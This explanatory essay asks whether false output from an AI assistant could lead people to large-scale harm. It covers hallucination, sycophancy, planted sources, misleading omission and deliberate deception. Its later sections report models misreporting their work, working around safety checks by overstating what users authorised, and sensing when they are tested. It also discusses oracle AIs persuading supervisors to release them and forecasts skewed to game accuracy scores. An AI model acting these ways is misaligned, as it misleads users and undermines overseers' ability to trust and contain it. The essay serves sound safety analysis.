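# Could misleading information from an AI assistant lead people to take large-scale harmful actions?

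## What indirect loss of control means

An AI assistant answers questions, summarises documents, drafts text or gives advice, and leaves the consequential actions to people. It cannot itself move troops, spend money or close a border, but it can contribute to harm if people believe something false in its output and act on it. Indirect loss of control means that people keep the formal power to decide, but get outcomes they did not intend because their decisions rest on false AI output.

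Suppose an official in an agriculture ministry has until Friday to advise on whether grain exports may continue. Forty regional offices have sent in reports on their stores, and the official asks an AI assistant for a two-page summary. The summary gives the reserve in the three largest provinces as twelve weeks, but the figure in the reports is twelve days. The official recommends continuing exports. A colleague in the trade ministry agrees, relying on a briefing that another assistant drafted from the same summary. The minister approves the recommendation, the ships leave, and the provinces run short before anyone checks with the warehouses.

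Nobody in this story lost any authority. The official could have ignored the summary and the minister could have refused to sign. Five things had to happen in sequence all the same:

1. An assistant produced a false statement.
2. Someone believed it.
3. That person passed it on. (In other cases many people get the same statement directly from the same system.)
4. People acted on it at scale.
5. Nobody caught the error in time.

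A break at any link prevents the harm, so the probability of the whole chain is the chance that a statement is false, times the chance that someone believes it if it is false, and so on for each later link. If each of the five links held one time in ten (a figure chosen only for the arithmetic), one question in 100,000 would lead to harm. At that rate, ten million consequential questions a year would lead to a hundred cases, even though the risk to a single ministry would seem small.

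The last link needs particular care because checks are often less separate than they look. Suppose two reviewers each miss one error in ten. If each checks the regional reports separately, both will miss the same error about one time in a hundred. If the second reviewer only reads what the first one wrote, the second review may add nothing, leaving the figure near one in ten. Engineers call it common-cause failure when several checks fail at once because they depend on the same faulty thing. An independent check tests a claim without relying on the AI output or anything derived from it. The telephone call to the warehouse would have been an independent check, but the trade ministry's agreement was not.

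### Where the falsehood comes from, and why people accept it

A false premise is an untrue statement of fact on which someone bases a decision. The incorrect figure of twelve weeks became a false premise when the official relied on it.

Such a number can arise in several ways. A hallucination is a fluent statement by a language model that is false or has no support in its sources. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear, and it might have produced the same figure if the official had written that reserves were surely fine and asked for confirmation. Deception is a stronger notion, which the second edition of the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes as behaviour that systematically produces false beliefs in others. This definition is based on a system's outputs and their effects, and makes no assumption about whether the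 system has experiences.

An ordinary error and a deception look alike to the minister, since the briefing contains the same wrong number either way. The difference matters for the fifth link because an ordinary error remains unchanged until someone finds it, while a deceptive system could adapt its output to anticipated checks.

Over-reliance means following AI output more than its accuracy warrants. A person can therefore act on a false premise without over-relying. For example, it may be sensible to trust a source that is right 99 times in 100, even though the one wrong answer may still do damage. One cause of over-reliance is automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated system's output without enough scrutiny. It can lead people to follow wrong advice, or to overlook a problem because the system didn't flag it.

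### Two routes to losing control

The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025) distinguishes active from passive loss of control, a distinction later papers have also used. In active loss of control, an AI system behaves in ways that undermine human control, for instance by obscuring what it is doing or making itself hard to shut down. In passive loss of control, people stop exercising meaningful oversight even though the system does not resist them. They may have delegated decisions that are too opaque, complex or fast for anyone to review, or they may trust the system so much that they no longer check it. Companies and governments may also delegate more than they would like in order to keep up with rivals.

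The active route requires a lot from the AI. Bengio and colleagues list the abilities to hide behaviour from oversight, to plan and act autonomously in complex environments, and to evade attempts to regain control. The system would also need a propensity to use these abilities to escape human control, whether because someone instructed it to or because it is misaligned, meaning it tends to behave in ways that conflict with human intentions. And people would have to deploy it somewhere with enough access to do harm.

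Passive loss of control requires none of this and can happen with a mediocre system, provided that people trust it. A fairly good system may be worse in this respect, because people stop checking output that has usually been correct. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026), which applies a hazard-analysis method from safety engineering, includes this failure in its catalogue, describing a controller that becomes overconfident because of past performance and stops scrutinising outputs. The catalogue condenses about 250 scenarios that a language model helped to generate, so it is evidence that the failure is recognisable, but not of how often it occurs.

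| | Active loss of control | Passive loss of control |
|---|---|---|
| What the AI must be able to do | Conceal its behaviour, carry out long plans, evade correction | Produce output that people find good enough to trust |
| What the AI must tend to do | Use those abilities against oversight | Nothing special; ordinary error is enough |
| What people must do | Give the system access and permissions, then fail to detect or stop it | Delegate decisions, or stop checking |
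| How people could regain control | Overcome a system that works against them; in severe cases extremely costly or impossible | Start checking again, and rebuild lost skills and staff |

Indirect loss of control can fall in either column. It could happen by the active route if a system gave the ministry a false figure in pursuit of some goal of its own, or by the passive route if a model changed "days" to "weeks".

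The passive route in the bottom row is easy to reverse in the sense that nothing resists the attempt, but organisations lose staff and skills while they rely on a machine. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Klarna, a payments company that reported in 2024 that AI assistants were handling two-thirds of its customer service chats. Klarna shrank its workforce, later admitted that it had gone too far, and began hiring again. The paper also cites research in which endoscopists who used AI continuously became worse at finding growths in the bowel. The consequences of earlier decisions also remain, so even if the ministry goes back to reading the regional reports on Monday, the grain is already at sea.

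### Whether over-reliance counts as loss of control

Definitions differ on this, and the grain case is a fair test of them because the ministry could have switched the assistant off at any moment.

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI refers to "humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". In *The Loss of Control Playbook*, Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, point out that "reliably" is arguably broad enough to cover a coding system that wiped a company's production database after being explicitly told to change nothing. By the same reasoning, an assistant that returns a wrong figure when someone asks for an accurate summary is not under reliable direction either. The ministry's grain case, which the definition seems at first to exclude, might therefore qualify. Oddly, it would qualify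 because the assistant failed to follow instructions, and the definition doesn't mention the officials who believed it.

The 2025 *International AI Safety Report* defines a loss of control scenario as one in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control "with no clear path to regaining control". The report names the passive kind as one version of the concern, then devotes the rest of the chapter to the active kind, while noting that the field has no standard terminology. A ministry that had stopped checking summaries altogether would fit the passive description, but one that failed to check them on a single Friday probably would not.

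In the 2026 edition, Bengio and colleagues limit the chapter on loss of control to active scenarios. Passive loss of control keeps its glossary entry, but the chapter leaves it to a footnote, which refers the reader to a later chapter on risks to human autonomy. That later chapter covers automation bias and the effect of hallucination and sycophancy on people's ability to make informed decisions. Anyone who looks up "loss of control" to learn about officials and false summaries will therefore find very little, although the material is a few pages further on. The loss of control chapter's scope is slightly wider on recovery, since it now includes cases where regaining control is "either extremely costly or impossible". This settles a doubt that Stix and colleagues had raised about whether the 2025 wording covered the first kind of case.

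*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (October 2026) still uses the term narrowly. It repeats the split between active and passive loss of control but covers only active cases that no human intended. There is a reasonable argument for this, because a term that covers both a chatbot slipping past a guardrail and human extinction is of little use to someone writing an emergency plan. *Signals in the Noise* (2026), a study of how to detect loss of control from public sources, notes that the chatbot case is technically a loss of control event, and a policy practitioner interviewed for it called the concept "poorly defined to date".

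### Grading cases by severity and persistence

Stix and colleagues deal with the problem by grading cases on two axes, severity and persistence. Severity is how many people an event affects and how badly. Persistence is how hard it is to interrupt the harm, which includes stopping both the AI system and the process it has set going. They sort cases into three bands. A deviation causes some harm but is fairly easy to contain. Bounded loss of control does great damage that people can contain with difficulty, perhaps at great cost. Strict loss of control is maximally severe and permanent, as in human extinction.

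A threshold of about $1.4 billion in losses separates Deviation from the Bounded band. It is adjusted for inflation from a 2011 US government risk assessment, which treated a cyberattack on data as a national-level event once losses reached $1 billion. To fill in the chart, the researchers reviewed 130 works and found 40 loss of control scenarios, but judged only 12 concrete enough to estimate losses for. The smallest estimate was $30 billion and four scenarios ended in extinction, so none of the 12 was a Deviation.

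The scheme has a weakness that matters for false premises. The researchers lacked separate data for severity and persistence, so they used the same dollar estimate for both, and the two always match on their chart. In the grain case they differ, because the error itself takes one telephone call to correct, while a shortage may last until the next harvest. The scheme also leaves out human disempowerment, which some writers expect to happen gradually as society depends more on AI. Still, it is sensible to ask how much any case costs and how hard it is to repair, whichever route led to it.

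### Control as getting what one set out to get

Chin and colleagues start by defining control, which they say writers on loss of control seldom do. They define it as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. Goals that are certain to be met anyway don't count, which is why nobody controls the sunrise.

Achieving a goal requires, among other things, a working loop of three steps. Sensing takes in information about the world, decision-making chooses a response, and intervention carries it out. Each step can fail on its own. Sensing fails when information is missing, distorted, too coarse or out of date. On Air France Flight 447, for example, ice crystals blocked the airspeed sensors, and the unreliable readings ultimately led to the crash.

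On this account, the ministry's failure was in sensing. Its goal was reasonable, its decision made sense for a twelve-week reserve, and the ports carried out their orders. Chin and colleagues draw here on the cyberneticians Roger Conant and W. Ross Ashby, who proved that a good regulator must have a good model of whatever it regulates. Once the model is wrong, deciding and acting competently doesn't prevent the harm, and efficiency only makes the ministry ship the grain sooner.

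People can lose control without any AI gaining it, even when the AI systems involved are far less capable than humans. Whether control has been lost also depends on whose control is meant and at what level. The ministry still controlled its shipping schedule but could no longer ensure that the provinces were fed, while the exporters got exactly what they wanted.

In safety engineering, Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025) take a similar view in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*. They model people and AI as parts of one control structure and consider control lost when that structure leaves its safe bounds, which can happen even when every component works as designed. However, their analysis covers a simple arrangement and does not yet fully address controllers that are part human and part AI.

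The obvious objection to Chin and colleagues' definition is that it is broad. A bad map or a dishonest adviser can cause loss of control in their sense, and they accept that such cases have existed for a long time. That seems right, and it means that the label doesn't indicate how serious a case is. Judging severity requires something like the Apollo scale. AI assistants mainly extend the reach of bad advice, which is an old problem, because one model answers a great many people.

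### What counts as large-scale

A false premise can cause large-scale harm through one grave decision, such as the minister's signature, or through many small decisions that contain the same error. If an assistant gave two million small firms the same wrong tax rule and each lost $700 by it, the total would be $1.4 billion, which would reach Apollo's threshold, though no single firm would have noticed anything unusual. The losses would add up because every firm made the same mistake. If the firms had made separate mistakes, they would have erred in different directions, and some of the errors would have canceled out.

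The five links apply differently to the two forms. A grave decision depends on the third link, because whoever asked the question has to pass the false statement on to whoever has the authority to decide. With many small decisions, the assistant gives the statement directly to each person who acts on it. The chances of catching the error also differ. Several people usually review a minister's decision, though often against a deadline. A small firm's tax return may not be reviewed at all, although a tax office could find the pattern in two million wrong returns, perhaps a year too late.

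## How an assistant comes to supply false premises

A false premise can enter an assistant's output in five ways. The model may invent it (hallucination), go along with a mistake the user has already made (sycophancy), repeat a source that is wrong, leave out a fact that would change the user's understanding, or deceive the user deliberately. Whether two million firms get the same wrong tax rule or different ones depends on which of these caused the error. Some of these errors are much easier to catch than others, and all of them get harder to catch once someone has copied the statement out of the chat.

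### Hallucination

Developers first train a language model to imitate a very large body of text (pretraining), then adjust it to be more useful and accurate (post-training). *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) traces confident errors to both stages.

Their argument about pretraining begins with an easier task, telling true statements from false ones. Take a pile of statements, half of them true and half plausible but false, and use the model as a sorter by counting a statement as valid if the model gives it a probability above a certain threshold. A model that generated only true statements would give the false ones almost no probability, so it would sort the pile well. It follows that a model that sorts badly must also generate falsehoods. The result is a lower bound:

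error rate when generating ≥ 2 × error rate when sorting − (number of valid answers ÷ number of wrong answers) − δ

The last term, δ, measures how far the model's probabilities are from the true frequencies at that threshold, and ordinary pretraining pushes it close to zero. The middle term is also tiny for a question about a person's birthday, which has 364 wrong answers and two valid ones (the right date and "I don't know"). So a model that misclassifies a tenth of such statements will give a wrong date at least 19% of the time.

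A model can't reliably sort true statements from false ones when the facts follow no pattern. It can learn the regularities of spelling, but it can't work out a person's birthday from their name. For facts like these, Kalai and colleagues show that the error rate after pretraining should be at least the share of facts that appear exactly once in the training data. If 20% of birthdays appear only once, the model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. When the researchers asked DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese open model, for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew, it gave three different dates in three attempts, all wrong.

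The wrong grain figure in the ministry's summary is a different kind of hallucination because it contradicts a document the assistant was given. DeepSeek-V3 made a similar error when it answered "2" or "3" when asked how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK". DeepSeek-R1, which works through a problem in writing before it answers, counts letters reliably. Better models can reduce this kind of error, but a model cannot use reasoning to recover a birthday that was missing from its training data.

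The proof doesn't show that hallucination is inevitable. A program that answered a fixed list of questions from a database, and otherwise returned "I don't know", would never hallucinate. Post-training could move a model toward this behavior, but Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual way of grading models discourages it. Most tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for anything else, so a guess with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.1 points on average, while "I don't know" earns zero. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined gave no credit for "I don't know".

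They propose stating a confidence target t in the test's instructions and deducting t/(1−t) points for each wrong answer. With a target of 90%, each wrong answer loses nine points. A model with 80% confidence in its answer would then lose one point on average by answering (0.8 − 0.2 × 9 = −1), so it would do better to abstain.

### Error rates in 2026

Ranking AI models by accuracy alone can favour a model that gives more wrong answers. *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026), from the testing company Artificial Analysis, tests factual recall in fields such as law, health and business. Its main score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, with no penalty for refusing to answer. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy, at 68%, but its main score is 46, which means it gets about 22% of the questions wrong. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon has the best main score,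 54, and its published figures imply that it gets about 59% right and 5% wrong.

The same test includes a "hallucination rate", which is the share of wrong answers among all responses that were not correct. The other responses in that group are refusals and partial answers. Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest rate at 4%, Gemini 4 Carbon has 11%, and the figures for Fable 5.1 work out to about 69%. This means Fable 5.1 usually gives a wrong answer when it doesn't have the right one, not that 69% of its statements are false.

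Claude Opus 5 showed the same trade-off earlier in the year. It answered more often when uncertain, and its hallucination rate rose 14 points to 50%, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 costs well below Fable 5*. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which are one model with different safeguards, likewise reports that the model abstains less often than its predecessor, Mythos 5, and gives more correct and more incorrect answers. Grading that rewards guessing could explain this change, but developers might also make the same choice because customers dislike refusals.

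On OpenAI's own hallucination test, GPT-6 Astra scores 4.2% and the older GPT-5.6 Sol scores 12.2%. Forlini (2026) found in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* that OpenAI changed the scores to 2% and 9.4% on launch day and later changed them back. Two Stanford researchers told Forlini that OpenAI's technical documentation barely describes the test and omits even the number of questions. The improvement from Sol to Astra may well be real, but outsiders cannot compare the scores with anyone else's.

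Recall tests also differ from what an official asks of an assistant. *HALLUHARD* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) came closer, using 950 opening questions on law, medicine, research and coding, each followed by further questions from a second model. The assistant had to cite a source for every factual claim, and an automated judge read the full text of the sources to check whether they supported the claims. For coding, the judge looked for invented software packages and functions instead. Claude Opus 4.5 with web search did best, but still failed about 30% of the time, compared with about 60% without search. These models date from late 2025, so current ones may do better. An unsupported claim can also be true, so 30% is an upper estimate of how often claims were false on these deliberately hard questions.

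Search helped more with finding real sources than with describing them correctly. On the research questions, it cut Opus 4.5's rate of faulty references from 38.6% to 7%, but the rate of claims that the cited source did not support only fell from 83.9% to 29.5%, according to The Decoder's *New benchmark shows AI models still hallucinate far too often*. A reader who clicks a link and finds a real paper therefore still has little evidence that the claim is right.

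### Sycophancy

Much post-training relies on human ratings. People compare pairs of answers, and the developer trains a separate "reward model" to predict which answer they will prefer, then trains the assistant to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. This reinforces whatever raters like, including things they like for bad reasons. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) argues that raters often prefer a fluent, confident answer to a hedged one, so a plausible fabrication can earn more reward than "I don't know".

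An assistant can learn to agree with users' mistakes in the same way. Suppose 100 users each state a mistaken belief, and 60 would give a thumbs-up to an answer that agrees with them, but only 40 would give one to an answer that corrects them. Training on those ratings pushes the model towards agreeing, although the agreeing answer is wrong in all 100 cases.

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. Users soon noticed that it flattered them and endorsed bad ideas, and OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April. The company later explained that it had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which, together with other changes, had weakened the signal that previously held sycophancy in check. Some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the standard evaluations looked good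 and users in a small trial seemed to like the new version. None of OpenAI's launch checks tested specifically for sycophancy. The trial was a poor safeguard because it measured users' approval, which the training had already overemphasised.

A false premise is most likely to go unchallenged when the user's question already contains it. BullshitBench consists of 100 questions that sound plausible but make no sense, such as how a switch from tabs to spaces in a company's code will affect customer retention. GPT-5.5 pushed back on about 45% of them and the more expensive GPT-5.5 Pro on about 35%, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 tops benchmarks but still hallucinates frequently* (2026). Anthropic's models did best overall. Peter Gostev, who reported the results, suspects that models often use the extra computing time to rationalise the nonsense. An official who begins a question with "since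 reserves are fine" is likewise relying on the assistant to object if they aren't.

### Wrong, outdated and planted sources

An assistant can also give false information by accurately repeating a source that is wrong. Large training datasets contain many factual errors, and models repeat some of them, although Kalai and colleagues note that post-training removes certain common misconceptions. A model's training data also stops at a cutoff date. Web search can supply newer pages, but the assistant may repeat their mistakes too.

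In *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, the British fact-checking charity Full Fact put the same 22 questions to leading chatbots every day for ten weeks. Many of the answers were accurate, and no chatbot repeated the core misinformation behind the more sensitive civic questions. However, chatbots sometimes presented outdated information as current or missed a change in a policy or figure. Twenty-two questions are too few to estimate a general error rate, but the repeated tests show that a chatbot that answers a question correctly one day may get it wrong on another.

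Someone can exploit the same weakness on purpose. An assistant with web search turns the question into a query, retrieves a handful of pages and writes its answer from passages in them. A planted page only has to be retrieved and look relevant, which is easier on an obscure subject with few competing pages. Attackers can also hide instructions to the assistant in a page, a technique called prompt injection. Anthropic describes Mythos 5.1 as its most robust model so far on an outside test of such attacks, but that result concerns hidden instructions, and a page that simply states a false grain figure doesn't contain any.

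Checking citations doesn't help much here either. Fan and colleagues test whether a source supports the claim that cites it, and they deliberately treat stale data and bad retrieval as separate problems, so an assistant that accurately quoted a planted page would pass their test.

### True sentences that give a false picture

The ministry's summary could have misled the minister without containing any wrong figures. It might have read: "Thirty-seven of the forty regional offices report sixteen weeks of grain. Nationally, reserves cover 62 days." Both sentences can be true while the three largest provinces have twelve days left. If those provinces eat half the country's grain and the rest have 112 days left, the national average is (12 + 112) ÷ 2 = 62 days. The minister would see two months' supply even though half the population was less than two weeks from a shortage.

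A two-page summary of forty reports must leave out nearly everything. It may keep what most of the reports have in common and drop the exception that ought to decide the matter. Full Fact found this kind of omission when it tested chatbots on questions where the rules differ between the four nations of the United Kingdom. Several gave one broad answer without the necessary caveats, stating a real rule that didn't apply to everyone who might have been asking.

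Methods that break an answer into separate claims and verify each one would give the grain summary a perfect score. Anthropic's behavioural audit does look for omissions directly. One model probes another in about 4,100 simulated sessions, and a judge model scores several dozen traits, including "important omissions", meaning failures to mention facts that the user would clearly find important. Mythos 5.1 scored better than earlier models on sycophancy and on misrepresenting the files it was given, but was broadly similar to recent models on omissions. The scores are only meaningful for comparing models, so they don't measure how often a real summary misleads.

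### Deliberate deception

The kind of deception that worries people most would involve a model that represents the truth internally but outputs something else to serve an aim of its own. Most of what developers have observed so far lacks at least one of these features.

An assistant sometimes supplies false premises because its deployer has instructed it to, for the deployer's own purposes. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 is more likely than other recent Claude models to follow a system prompt (the deployer's standing instructions) that tells it to assert things it knows to be false, provided it judges the harm to be low.

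In other cases, the model misreports its own work. During training, Mythos 5.1's final report contradicted what it had done in 0.18% of episodes, compared with 0.59% for Opus 4.6 on the same tasks. Anthropic built the detector to flag only clear-cut cases, so the true rate is probably higher. The measured rate also depends heavily on the test. In another Anthropic test, summarised in Digital Applied's *Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5* (2026), the share of dishonest summaries of coding work fell from 65.2% for Sonnet 4.6 to 4.6% for Fable 5. A false report about work can easily become a false premise about the world. If an assistant says it has read all forty regional reports after reading only thirty, the official will think the summary covers provinces that it leaves out.

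Anthropic's monitoring of internal use also found Mythos 5.1 working around safety checks to finish users' tasks, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorised. This occurred in fewer than 0.01% of monitored outputs, and the company found no long-term strategic deception. That finding is only partly reassuring, because the model is among the most capable Anthropic has tested at completing hidden side tasks without detection, and the judge in the behavioural audit was Mythos 5, a close relative that could share its blind spots.

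Models behave much worse in scenarios designed to tempt them. Kumarage, Bauer and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Strategic Reasoning Risks in AI*, ran 11 open models through more than 1,000 scenarios covering seven kinds of strategic misbehaviour, chosen partly because of deceptive behaviour that Anthropic and OpenAI had documented in 2025. Some scenarios were games with hidden roles, in which bluffing helps a player win. Rates of detected misbehaviour ranged from 14% to 73%. These figures include misbehaviour other than deception and come from situations that invite deception, so they don't indicate how often an assistant would deceive an official. Newer generations scored much better, although the researchers suggest that these models may increasingly recognise when they are being tested.

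In practice, falsehoods from a system with an aim would differ from errors by consistently serving that aim. Mistakes in forty unrelated summaries would not all favour exports. The system would do best to place its falsehoods where nobody was likely to look. Whether it could also persuade people is a separate question, which researchers have studied in experiments.

### How a false statement gains authority

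Later readers of the twelve-week figure are worse off than the official in the grain case, who at least knows that it came from an assistant and can still open the regional reports.

The format changes first. When the official pastes the summary into the ministry's template, it gains a crest, a reference number and numbered paragraphs, which readers normally take as signs that someone has checked the contents. Caveats tend to disappear at the same time, so "about twelve weeks, though some of the tables were hard to read" becomes "twelve weeks".

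The figure's origin then becomes harder to trace. The trade ministry's briefing attributes it to the Ministry of Agriculture, which is accurate as far as it goes but hides that nobody there calculated it. The origin may have been unclear from the start, since Full Fact found that chatbots were inconsistent in attributing their claims to sources. Once a third document cites both ministries, the figure seems to have two official sources, even though both rely on the same summary. Fabricated citations have ended up in government documents in much the same way.

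When a second assistant reads the briefing, the first assistant's hallucination becomes part of its input, so it can summarise the briefing perfectly, cite it correctly and still repeat the error. Fan and colleagues measured a small version of this within single conversations, where models hallucinated more in later turns as they built on their own earlier mistakes. In the ministry, different people and systems build on the earlier mistakes, and none of them read the original reports.

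False statements can take the same route through the public web. Full Fact's *AI-Generated Misinformation in the UK* examined 112 AI-generated or AI-altered items, including false statements from chatbots, that people in the UK had seen tens of millions of times between January 2025 and March 2026. The analysts judged 94 of them substantively false or misleading. The items were not a random sample, so that proportion is not a reliable estimate for AI-generated content in general. Assistants can still retrieve any of the items that remain online.

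### How the five sources compare

The comparison below mixes measurements with judgement. Only the frequency of hallucination has been measured even moderately well, and the rate depends heavily on the test.

| Source of the falsehood | How often it occurs | How consistent the errors are | How easily a check finds them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination | Often on obscure facts, seldom on well-documented ones | Often differ from one attempt to the next | Fairly easily, by asking again or reading the cited source |
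| Sycophancy | Mainly when the user's question reveals a view | Alike for users who share the same mistake | Fairly easily, if someone asks the question neutrally |
| Bad inputs | Mostly where rules have changed or little material exists | The same for everyone whose assistant reads that source | With difficulty, because the source supports the claim |
| Omission and framing | Unknown, probably common in short summaries | Probably similar for similar requests | With difficulty, because each sentence is true |
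| Deliberate deception | Rare in monitored use, frequent in some contrived tests | Would lean towards the system's aim | Unknown, because the system could adapt to the check |

If an assistant hallucinates a tax rule, it may well give the next firm a different one, just as DeepSeek-V3 gave different birthdays. Researchers use this kind of inconsistency to detect hallucinations. An outdated page on a tax authority's website is worse, because an assistant relying on it could give every firm the same wrong rule, and a second assistant would confirm it. Predictions are even harder to check afterwards, because people who act on a prediction can make it come true.

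For a single grave decision, an omission may be more dangerous than a hallucination. An aide who checked the hallucinated "twelve weeks" against the regional reports would find "twelve days" and catch the error within minutes. The same aide could recalculate the national average of 62 days, find it correct, and send the summary to the minister without noticing what it left out.

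## Theoretical arguments about an AI that only advises

Well before chatbots were widely used, writers on AI safety discussed a system like the ministry's assistant. They called it an oracle, an AI that only answers questions. It seemed safe because people would make every decision themselves and could ignore any answer they distrusted.

In the mailing-list message *Re: Passive AI*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom gave a practical reason for building an oracle first. A wise user could ask it how to make later steps safer, and although an unwise user might ask it dangerous questions, that user would presumably have built an unsafe AI that changes the world directly without one.

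Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012), in *Thinking inside the box*, concluded that an oracle, an AI that only answers questions, might be safer than an unrestricted AI but could still be dangerous, because its answers affect the world through the people who read them. A capable enough system could use bribery, blackmail or a show of kindness to win more freedom from the people controlling it. It could also give answers whose side effects eventually led to its release.

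*Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) presents a simple model in which an oracle chooses one output from a long list, and at least one output on the list would lead people to release it. Release brings the highest possible reward, so a system that is good at maximising reward picks that output, however well its engineers have isolated the computer. The conclusion depends on such an output existing, which the paper deliberately assumes as a worst case. The paper does mention informal games in which one person played the oracle and another its supervisor, and the "oracle" persuaded the supervisor to release it surprisingly often.

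*Dreams of Friendliness*, an early essay, raises a worry that applies even if the oracle has no aims of its own. People would be using answers they couldn't have worked out themselves, and the oracle might not weigh the consequences of an answer as they would. If the official in the grain case asked how to raise export revenue this month, "sell the provincial reserves" could be a correct answer and still cause harm that the official forgot to ask about.

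The obvious defence is to think about each answer before acting on it. *Chess as a Testing Grounds for the Oracle Approach to AI Safety* (2020) proposes a way to measure how well that works. A chess player gets advice from an oracle that may be trying to make the player lose. The chance of a hostile oracle is high enough that ignoring all the advice would be better than following all of it. The experiment would test whether a player who examines each suggestion can do better than one who ignores them all. Even a good result would apply imperfectly to government decisions, because a minister can't see all the relevant facts, such as what is in the warehouses, the way a chess player can see the whole board.

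### Predictions that change what they predict

An assistant's false forecast can come true because people act on it. If a ministry warns that bread will run out, households may buy three weeks' supply at once and empty the shops. In *Self-fulfilling Prophecy in Practical and Automated Prediction*, King and Mertens (2023) describe a self-fulfilling prophecy as, roughly, a prediction that brings about its own truth, and argue that automation makes the problem worse. A forecast can also make itself false. In *Performative Prediction: Past and Future*, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) give the example of a forecast of light traffic, which attracts drivers to the road and fills it.

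The economist Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that this effect made it impossible to forecast the economy with theory and statistics alone. In 1954 Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, showed that an accurate public forecast can still exist. Suppose a newspaper forecasts a candidate's share of the vote, and the forecast sways some voters. A forecast of 0% can't be too high and a forecast of 100% can't be too low, so if the result changes smoothly with the forecast, some forecast, called a fixed point, must equal the result it causes.

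Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) brought the idea into machine learning in *Performative Prediction*. They describe a bank that judges a borrower to be risky and so charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely. If the borrower defaults, the bank's records seem to confirm its judgement. They proved that a bank that keeps retraining its model on such records will settle on a fixed point, a model that further retraining doesn't change, if borrowers don't respond too strongly to the model and the bank's measure of error is mathematically well behaved.

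Armstrong and O'Rourke's toy economy shows how a forecast can change the outcome it predicts. One company would make a profit of 6 if nobody published a forecast. With a published forecast, its profit is 70% of that figure plus 60% of the forecast, so a forecast of 6 produces a profit of 4.2 + 3.6 = 7.8. If the forecaster learns from this and predicts 7.8 next time, the profit will be 8.9, then 9.5, and so on up to 10.5, where forecast and profit agree. If each extra unit of forecast raised profit by more than one unit, instead of 0.6, both would rise without limit. At 10.5 the forecaster looks perfect, and nobody could tell from the latest records that the profit would have been 6 without any forecast. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare such stable points to echo chambers.

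They also distinguish between a forecaster that scores well by learning, which means fitting the world as it is, and one that scores well by steering, which means moving the world towards outcomes that are easier to predict. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which a newspaper publishes an AI's forecast of whether a bank will suffer a run, which readers use to decide whether to withdraw their money. The paper's formula for the readers' response has three fixed points, at 10%, 60% and 90%, where the forecast equals the probability of a run once readers have responded to it.

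Suppose the newspaper rewards its AI using the quadratic rule, a standard accuracy score that gives a perfect forecast 1. An honest forecast of either 10% or 90% scores 0.82 on average, although the bank probably survives in the first case and probably fails in the second. According to the formula, announcing that a run is certain raises its true probability to 94.6% and scores 0.892 on average, the highest available. An AI that maximised this score would therefore exaggerate the danger of a run and help to cause one.

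Oesterheld and colleagues prove that the problem extends beyond one scoring formula. Under fairly mild assumptions about how the world responds, a forecast other than 0% or 100% is almost never both honest and the best-scoring choice. For yes-or-no questions, a designer can make the gap between the honest forecast and the best-scoring one as small as desired if the forecast's influence is limited, but this is impossible for questions with three or more outcomes. Errors above 5–10% were common in their simulations.

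In Abram Demski's short story *The Parable of Predict-O-Matic* (2019), a company's engineers train a prediction machine for accuracy alone and begin to suspect that it is making its predictions come true. Whether a real assistant would do this depends on its training. A model trained to predict existing text can't raise its score by influencing people, because the text has already been written. It would have an incentive to influence them if its developer rewarded forecasts according to what happened after people read them. An assistant without that incentive can still set off a bank run, but only by accident.

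### Rewarding answers that nobody reads

Armstrong and O'Rourke's remedy, which they call a counterfactual oracle, is to reward an oracle only for answers that nobody sees. Each time someone asks a question, there is a small chance that the answer goes to a sealed automatic system, which waits for the event and scores the answer against it. Otherwise, the operators switch the oracle off with a reward of zero before anyone reads the answer. The reward is R = I × S, where S is the accuracy score and I is 1 if the answer stays hidden and 0 if it doesn't. The oracle can't increase its reward with a threat or a self-fulfilling forecast, because these only work if someone reads them, and nobody reads the answers that earn a reward.

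The oracle therefore predicts what would happen if nobody read its prediction. Armstrong and O'Rourke tested this by training a small neural network on their toy economy of 26 companies. Its error on hidden forecasts fell to zero, but its published forecasts stayed wrong. For example, a company with a published forecast of 6 went on to make 7.8. This kind of error is welcome in a warning. The ministry wants to know when the grain will run out if it does nothing, so that it can act and make the prediction false.

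The design has several practical drawbacks. Somebody must be able to measure the outcome afterwards, so asking whether a medical treatment will work is only useful if doctors still test the treatment when the answer is hidden. When it is hidden, users must go without it and can't ask a second oracle, because the first might then predict a world in which people had read the second one's reply. A ministry that needed an answer by a deadline would find this rule hard to follow.

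Armstrong and O'Rourke's other design limits an oracle to a short list of answers that people consider safe, such as "yes" and "no". This design works badly for questions where naming an outcome makes it likely, as when investors buy a share because the oracle picked it. Splitting a long answer between several oracles can reintroduce the danger, because individually harmless replies may be harmful when combined.

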